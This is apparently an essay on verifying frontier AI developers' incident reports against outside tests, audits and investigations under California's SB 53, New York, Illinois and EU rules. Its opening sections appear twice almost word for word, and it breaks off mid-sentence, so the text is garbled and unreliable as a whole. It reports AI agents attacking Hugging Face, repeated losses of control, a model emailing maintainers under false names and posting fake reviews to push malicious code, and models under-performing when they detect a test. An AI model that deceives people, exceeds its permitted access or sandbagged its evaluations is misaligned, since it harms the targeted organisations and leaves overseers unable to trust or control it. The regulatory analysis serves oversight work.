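# Checking frontier AI developers' incident reports against independent tests and audits

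## What developers report and what outsiders test

California and the European Union require the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to notify a public authority when one of their models causes certain severe harms or behaves in certain dangerous ways. New York and Illinois will begin requiring this in January 2027. Evidence about the same models also comes from outside these incident reports. Developers, governments and outside groups test what the models can do, auditors check the developers' practices, and investigators sometimes reconstruct an incident afterwards.

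A regulator who receives an incident report has a few paragraphs from the developer. Only the developer has the logs of what the model did, the alerts from its monitoring software and the staff who decided whether the event counted as an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with robust ways to check safety claims independently. Three months later, California's legislature cited the working group behind the report when it passed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review every report from a developer, but it doesn't specify anything to check the reports against.

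### What a developer must report

SB 53 calls the reportable event a "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
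- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

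Three of the categories therefore require actual harm, and the threshold is high. Stealing a model's weights triggers no report if nobody is hurt. On the natural reading, a model that breaks into a company's servers by itself and does $5 million of damage does not trigger one either, unless it also deceives its developer in the process. Only the deception category covers warning signs, and it exempts deception during an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR, also read this to mean that deception during a test for deception is not an incident. As worded, though, the exemption does not cover a model that tampers with its monitoring during a test of something else, such as its coding skill.

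SB 53 requires four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require logs, an analysis of causes, or the model's name, although a plain statement would almost have to name the model. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. It may amend the report later but need not. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, members of the public can also file reports through the portal that developers use.

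New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's four categories almost word for word but change the deadline. Both give developers 72 hours to report, starting when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This leaves less room for delay than in California, where a company that investigates slowly can argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" an incident.

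The European Union uses a different term, "serious incident", and a wider net. Companies can meet the EU AI Act's duties by following a voluntary code, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. (The Act has a separate reporting rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on that rule leaves out the duty on general-purpose models.)

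| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at | discovery | determination or reasonable belief | reasonable belief | awareness of the model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
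| Follow-up | optional | optional | optional | every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

Signatories to the EU code must therefore report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Conversely, a model that disables its developer's monitoring without further damage may be a critical safety incident in California, but under the EU code it looks more like a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories mention near misses only as background to an incident they are already reporting.

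The EU report is also much more detailed. The first version covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis follows, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguard that failed. The Commission has turned this list into a form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

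The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis lead to premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members are frontier AI developers, who have an obvious interest in light reporting duties. Still, I think anyone who has watched a company investigate a security breach would agree with the warning, because a report filed after 72 hours contains only first impressions.

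## What developers report and what outsiders test

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and the European Union legally require them to file an incident report with a public authority when one of their models causes certain severe harms or behaves in certain dangerous ways. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. Evidence about these models also comes from outside the incident reports. Developers, governments and outside groups test what the models can do, auditors check the developers' practices, and investigators sometimes reconstruct an incident afterwards.

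An incident report gives a regulator a few paragraphs from the developer, the only party with the logs of what the model did, the alerts from the monitoring software and the staff who decided whether the event counted as an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with robust means of checking safety claims independently. California's legislature cited the working group behind the report when it passed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, a few months later. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a developer but doesn't specify anything to check the reports against.

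### What a developer must report

SB 53 calls the reportable event a "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
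- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion; or evading the control of its developer or user.

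Three of the categories therefore require actual harm, and the threshold is high. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. On the natural reading, it also need not report a model that breaks into a company's servers by itself and does $5 million of damage, unless the model also deceived the developer in the process. Only the deception category covers a warning sign, and it exempts behaviour in any "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR, also take this to mean that deception during a test for deception is not an incident. As worded, though, the exemption does not cover a model that tampers with its monitoring during a test of something else, such as its coding skill.

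The report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to include logs, an analysis of causes, or even the model's name, although it could hardly describe the incident plainly without naming the model. The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Later amendments to the report are optional. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

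The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's four categories almost word for word but change the reporting deadline. Both give developers 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under California's law, a company that investigates slowly can argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" anything. That argument is harder to make under the New York and Illinois laws.

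The European Union uses a different term, "serious incident", and casts a wider net. Companies can meet the EU AI Act's duties by following a voluntary code, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. (The Act has a separate reporting rule for "high-risk" AI systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on that rule leaves out the duty on general-purpose models.)

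| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at | discovery | determination or reasonable belief | reasonable belief | awareness of the model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
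| Follow-up | optional | optional | optional | every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The theft of a model's weights is thus reportable under the EU code within five days even if nobody is harmed. Conversely, a model disabling its developer's monitoring without causing further damage may count as a critical safety incident in California, but under the code it looks more like a "near miss", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The code asks for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident.

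The EU report is also much more detailed. The first version covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the material available on the model's involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis can follow, covering details such as the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguard that failed. The Commission has turned this list into a form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

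The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that require a finished root-cause analysis, because they lead to premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members are developers and have an obvious interest in light reporting duties, but the point seems right, since a developer's findings 72 hours in are still preliminary.

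### Where the other evidence comes from

Developers produce much of the evidence about their models' risks themselves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a computer network or helping a novice towards a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before release and publish results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a model, and they can do this in the system card. They must also state how far third-party evaluators took part, though they may report that none did. The law counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it, so developers need not publish these summaries for models they use only in-house. Instead, they send the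 Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment for internal use, by default every three months.

Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test what a model can do, often before its release. Their own staff choose the tasks and judge the results, and they have no product to sell. They may also do safeguards-off testing, which uses a version of the model without the public version's protective filters, to learn what the model could do if those filters failed. Their weak point is access. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter noted that AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on what developers agree to hand over. Private evaluators have the same difficulty, which the EU code tries to ease. According to Kodama and Chen's summary of its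 terms, outside evaluators should get adequate access, computing power and documentation, with at least twenty business days recommended before release.

A third-party audit is an outside body's check of a developer's claims, records and practices against a stated standard. Illinois is the first state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer there must hire an auditor every year to determine whether it has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and public disclosure. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, but the audit covers it indirectly because a developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. Such an audit is better suited to checking whether a company has a working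 process for catching incidents than to checking whether it described any one of them correctly.

To check a developer's account of an incident, a regulator needs an independent investigation, in which outsiders reconstruct the incident from its original records. METR carried one out after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators try to establish what happened, in what order and why. They can contradict specific claims in an incident report, which no capability test can do. But an investigation covers only one event, somebody has to know about the event first, and the developer usually holds the records.

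### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A model's capability for harm is whether it can do something harmful, and its propensity is how often it does so unasked. Testers measure the capability to break into a network by instructing the model to break in and counting its successes. They measure the propensity by giving the model an ordinary job, such as repairing a fault on a server, in a setting where an attack is possible, and counting how often it attacks. A model may succeed nine times in ten when told to attack but never attack unasked, while another may often try unasked and fail.

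An incident report is better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it. If a model did break into a network in real use, then it is able to do so, at least under those conditions. One event is poor evidence of how often this happens, because the regulator doesn't know how many other tasks the model did without trouble.

Capability results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. Testers may give the model better tools, rewrite the prompts, or allow more attempts or computing time. A success shows that the model can do the task in that setting, but a failure may mean either that it can't or that the testers didn't try hard enough. When a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous skill, readers therefore need to know how much effort went into the tests.

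Propensity results have a different weakness, which is sample size. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent test runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate of harmful acts at about 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent. Over a million real tasks, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 harmful acts. The bound also applies to real use only if the test resembles it, a property the EU code calls external validity. A clean test result and a report of a serious incident can therefore both be accurate.

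### When agreement between sources counts

Researchers in other fields have long had to combine evidence that is flawed in different ways. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2016) describes how to do this when studying disease. Researchers address one question with several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated, and state the direction in which each bias is likely to shift the result. Agreement is most persuasive when the biases would have shifted the results in different directions.

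Suppose a developer reports that its model took part in a cyberattack but that a human did the hardest step because the model couldn't. The developer has reason to play down the model's role, so a regulator should expect any error to be in that direction. If a government institute has tested the same model with its safeguards off and worked hard to draw out its full capabilities, that test is more likely to overstate what the public version could do. If the model still failed at the hardest step, the two sources agree even though their errors would probably run in opposite directions, and the developer's account seems much more credible.

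Using different organisations isn't enough to get this benefit, because their checks can still share the same errors. The EU code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the company. Those rules reduce conflicts of interest, but a fully independent auditor who reads only the developer's logs will still miss whatever the logging missed. Tests can also share an error. The code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs, and such a model could produce falsely low scores for both the developer and a government institute.

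A system card and an incident report from the same company are not independent evidence. Both may rely on the same monitoring software, the same staff and the same interpretation of what counts as deception, and both may be shaped by the same commercial interest. If the monitoring can't detect a certain behaviour, the company will find no sign of it in testing and will report no incident after release. A regulator would then be wrong to treat the two documents as separate evidence that the behaviour is absent.

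An example with invented numbers shows how overconfident a regulator can become by treating a repeated answer as independent evidence. Suppose the regulator starts at even odds on whether a model has been evading its monitors. Each source answers "no" 90 per cent of the time when the model has not been evading them and 30 per cent of the time when it has. One "no" therefore triples the odds that the model has not, raising the regulator's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. A second "no" from a source with separate errors triples the odds again, raising confidence to 90 per cent. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that the second source merely repeats the first, the second "no" multiplies the odds by (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 1.14, and confidence rises only to 77 per cent.

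If a company's system card describes a model that tampered with its monitoring in tests, and a later incident report attributes similar behaviour to a software fault, the regulator has a good reason to ask for the logs. Shared tools and a shared interest don't explain why the two documents disagree. A system card may also include work by outsiders, such as a summary of an institute's result. That result can count as separate evidence once the regulator has read the institute's own version.

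## Which evidence a regulator can obtain

Whether a regulator can get the logs behind an incident report, or a testing institute's own account of its results, depends heavily on where the regulator is. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under SB 53 to demand anything more, although the state's attorney general can subpoena records. The UK and US testing institutes get access to models, often before release, but only as long as developers agree.

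### California

The Office of Emergency Services automatically receives incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments for the internal use of their models. The summaries may prove valuable because a system card need not cover experimental models meant only for internal research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such models, which should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't specify what a summary must contain, and a developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" of its choosing.

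Developers also publish their safety frameworks and pre-release risk summaries. They may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the office has no express right to read it.

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, doesn't define the review the office must carry out or give it power to demand logs, question staff or test the model. The office can ask for any of these, but a developer can decline. The office could also stop receiving some incident reports. It may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if that rule is at least as strict as California's, and developers could then choose to follow the federal rule, which might not require them to report to California.

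The attorney general has more power. He enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including failure to report an incident. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An incident report that contradicts a company's own test results may therefore violate the law. The attorney general can also hear from employees directly, because developers may not punish covered staff for telling him about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

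California has already used its subpoena power. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His complaint says OpenAI provided only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages about selected incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

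No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). Those laws cover much more than SB 53's narrow categories of incident. The suit may also eventually get the state OpenAI's records, since a judge can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence before trial. But litigation is too slow for a regulator who needs to know within weeks whether an incident report is accurate.

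### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office receives more evidence without asking. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, developers who sign must give the office a report on the risks of each new model around the time of its release. The report includes the results of their evaluations and any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Unlike its Californian counterpart, the AI Office should therefore already have a detailed account of the model when an incident report arrives, so it can start comparing the two immediately.

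The code's list of what developers must send the regulator binds only signatories, and Meta refused to sign when the code came out in 2025. Developers that haven't signed must still evaluate their most capable models and report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to compel developers, under Article 91 of the Act, to hand over the documentation they are required to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they have complied. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue". A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

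Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can do so if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can then appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or by other means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

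In the earlier example, the developer says a human carried out the hardest step of a cyberattack. The Commission could demand the logs, provided it needs them to judge compliance. If the logs were inconclusive, it could have experts test the model on that step. No authority in California can order such a test under SB 53. Neither article requires the Commission to announce a request or an evaluation, so it could use both powers without the public knowing.

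### The UK and US testing institutes

AISI and CAISI both test models under voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

Such access can be fragile, as AISI found out in September 2026. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* describes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a set of US organisations could use the model. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

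On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

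The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Telegraph first reported this, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated it. LBC also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the White House's request, although Bloomberg had earlier reported the decision without giving a reason.

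The interruption was short, but a regulator checking incident reports that September would have found pre-release AISI results for GPT-6 Astra and none for Mythos 5.1, for reasons unrelated to which model was more dangerous.

The word "voluntary" may also understate the US government's influence over American developers. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners see them "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Developers may therefore find a request from Washington hard to refuse, whatever the terms of their agreements with CAISI. This influence gives CAISI a better chance of access than AISI has, but no legal right to a developer's logs or incident reports.

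The table shows how each authority can obtain evidence. "Automatic" means the developer must send or publish the evidence without being asked, "can demand" means the authority has a legal power to get it, and "can ask" means the developer is free to refuse.

| Authority | Incident reports | Risk assessments | Outside evaluators' findings | Logs and internal records | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
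| California Office of Emergency Services | automatic | automatic, in summary | can ask | can ask | can ask |
| California attorney general | can demand | can demand | can demand | can demand | no specific power in SB 53 |
| European AI Office | automatic | automatic from code signatories | automatic from code signatories, where available | can demand | can demand |
| UK AISI | can ask | can ask | can ask | can ask | can ask |
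| US CAISI | can ask; California may pass them on | can ask | can ask | can ask | can ask |

### Why the evidence stays in separate places

Together, these authorities hold a good deal of evidence about any one model. It is difficult to combine because much of it is confidential and the rules don't provide for sharing between the bodies that would benefit most.

In California, incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, the law that normally lets people see government documents. Outside researchers will have to rely on a yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise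 a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A researcher who has tested a particular model will not be able to tell from the report whether that model was involved in an incident.

The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CAISI is part of the federal government, so the office could send it an incident report and ask whether the developer's account fits CAISI's own tests. CAISI would have no duty to answer, and it might not be eager to, because the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

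AISI and the European AI Office are not on California's list of recipients. The permission to share does not cover the internal-use summaries at all, and California's office must restrict those to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are therefore the hardest documents to compare with anyone else's evidence, although they are the most likely to help explain an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

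Europe has a similar problem. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information that developers give the Commission. The Commission may exchange this information with regulatory authorities in other countries if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. AISI has unusually detailed knowledge of how frontier models behave, but it isn't a regulatory authority, so this provision probably doesn't cover it.

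AISI also has a reason to be careful with its own results, because it might lose access to a developer's next model if it passed a damaging result to a foreign regulator without that developer's consent. Private evaluators face the same difficulty. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

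The developer's consent would remove many of these obstacles. A regulator that doubts an incident report can ask the developer to let AISI or a private evaluator send over its full results for the model involved. A refusal would be a reason to give less weight to any summary of those results in the developer's own documents. It wouldn't prove that the incident report is wrong, since the results may contain real security secrets.

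### The dispute over verification in SB 53

Critics of SB 53 noted early on that it lacks investigative powers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

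*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the fullest defence of SB 53. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to be confident of writing good detailed rules, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues proposed this "trust but verify" approach in 2025. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, also co-wrote the Carnegie report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another Carnegie co-author, now works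 at the Office of Emergency Services.

ARI has the stronger argument about the current law. SB 53 gives the office that reads the incident reports no way to check them, and the OpenAI case began much as ARI predicted. OpenAI has said that it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face, and the attorney general opened his investigation after the attack was public knowledge. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. SB 53's reporting system doesn't seem to have revealed any of these incidents.

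The Carnegie argument is stronger if SB 53 is a first step, which is how Ziosi and colleagues present it. They concede that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's ban on misleading statements is something to build on, and it will be much more useful once somebody has independent evidence to check developers' statements against.

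### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws to certify independent verification organisations and register AI auditors, although companies don't have to use either (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The same month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on stronger measures, including placing verifiers inside large developers' labs, independently checking the risk assessments that developers file, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those recently reported.

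The resulting recommendations would change most of the California rows in the table. They would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the verification organisations, which would have enough access to assess models continuously. These organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This may be the most useful proposal for checking incident reports, because the state would no longer depend on the developer's summary of what outsiders had found.

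CalMatters lists several other changes that bear on the evidence:

- developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical one;
- state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who checks them;
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees;
- developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

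The 48-hour deadline would make first reports less complete, so the recommendations would serve regulators better if the law also required a fuller follow-up report. Having the state assign evaluations would directly address the pressure Saurous described but remove only part of it, because auditors would still need the developer's cooperation day to day.

The state would also gain the power to order a model shut down immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every such order. It would be the office's first investigative role under the state's frontier AI law, though limited to the most extreme events.

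The recommendations the governor released on 18 November are not binding, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He did not mention mandatory independent testing in that pledge. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and says he will introduce AI safety legislation there. Members of Congress are already debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

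## Matching an incident report to the right test

Before comparing an incident report with a test result, a regulator has to check that both describe the same model under similar conditions. If they don't, the two documents may seem to contradict each other even when both are accurate, or to support each other when they are about different things.

Incident reports filed under the new laws are largely confidential, but in 2026 developers and testers published separate accounts of several cyber tests in which AI models attacked real organisations. AISI ran one of these tests. Several others took place in environments that Irregular, a security-testing firm, had built for leading developers, but the test that led to the Hugging Face attack did not.

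### AISI's evaluation of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to break into machines and find hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

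On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to extracts from AISI's technical report in Willison (2026). It emailed the project's maintainers under false names to try to get the change approved. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent used a second fake account to post a reassuring review. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

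AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert and then reviewed every run. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

### Conditions that have to match

A model's name may not identify its version. METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one in June. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put an updated Sol into ChatGPT in August but left the July version in Codex, its coding tool. If the July version caused an incident and the August version passed a test, the results would appear to conflict, but the update might have fixed the problem. If the July version passed a test and ChatGPT had had no incidents since August, both results would seem to show that Sol is safe, but they would concern different versions. Differences in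 behaviour between models can be large. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the Irregular incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

"Safeguards off" is also ambiguous. It can mean removing the filters around a model or using a version without the usual safety training. Anthropic's models in the Irregular tests had no filters but kept their safety training. If a developer reports that its public model blocked an attack that the model carried out in a safeguards-off test, the two results don't conflict, because the filters may have worked. The greater danger arises when the public model also carries out the attack, because the regulator may conclude that the test predicted the incident and look no further, even though the test did not show why the filters failed.

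Tools, internet access and running time determine what a model has the chance to do. A model on a sealed network can't attack a real company, so a clean result there doesn't support a developer's report of no incidents among models with web access. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempts supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, but that finding came from simulations, so its rates shouldn't be compared directly with July's. Short tests can also seem to contradict an accurate incident report. Irregular found that models usually strayed late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and the timeline of AISI's worst case covers more than 34 hours, so a two-hour test might never reproduce what the incident report describes.

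The instructions can matter just as much. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the latest message, in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier, and never without it. A test that keeps repeating the rules could therefore make an accurate incident report look exaggerated. A test and a report can also seem to agree because both describe a model attacking an outside system, even if one model ignored a clear prohibition and the other never received one.

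### From 10 runs to a rate

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, is about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. For a proportion *p* in *n* runs, its centre is (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), and it extends *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) on either side, with *z* = 1.96.

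This figure isn't a rate for any one model. AISI gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and Sol, which makes it possible to separate them:

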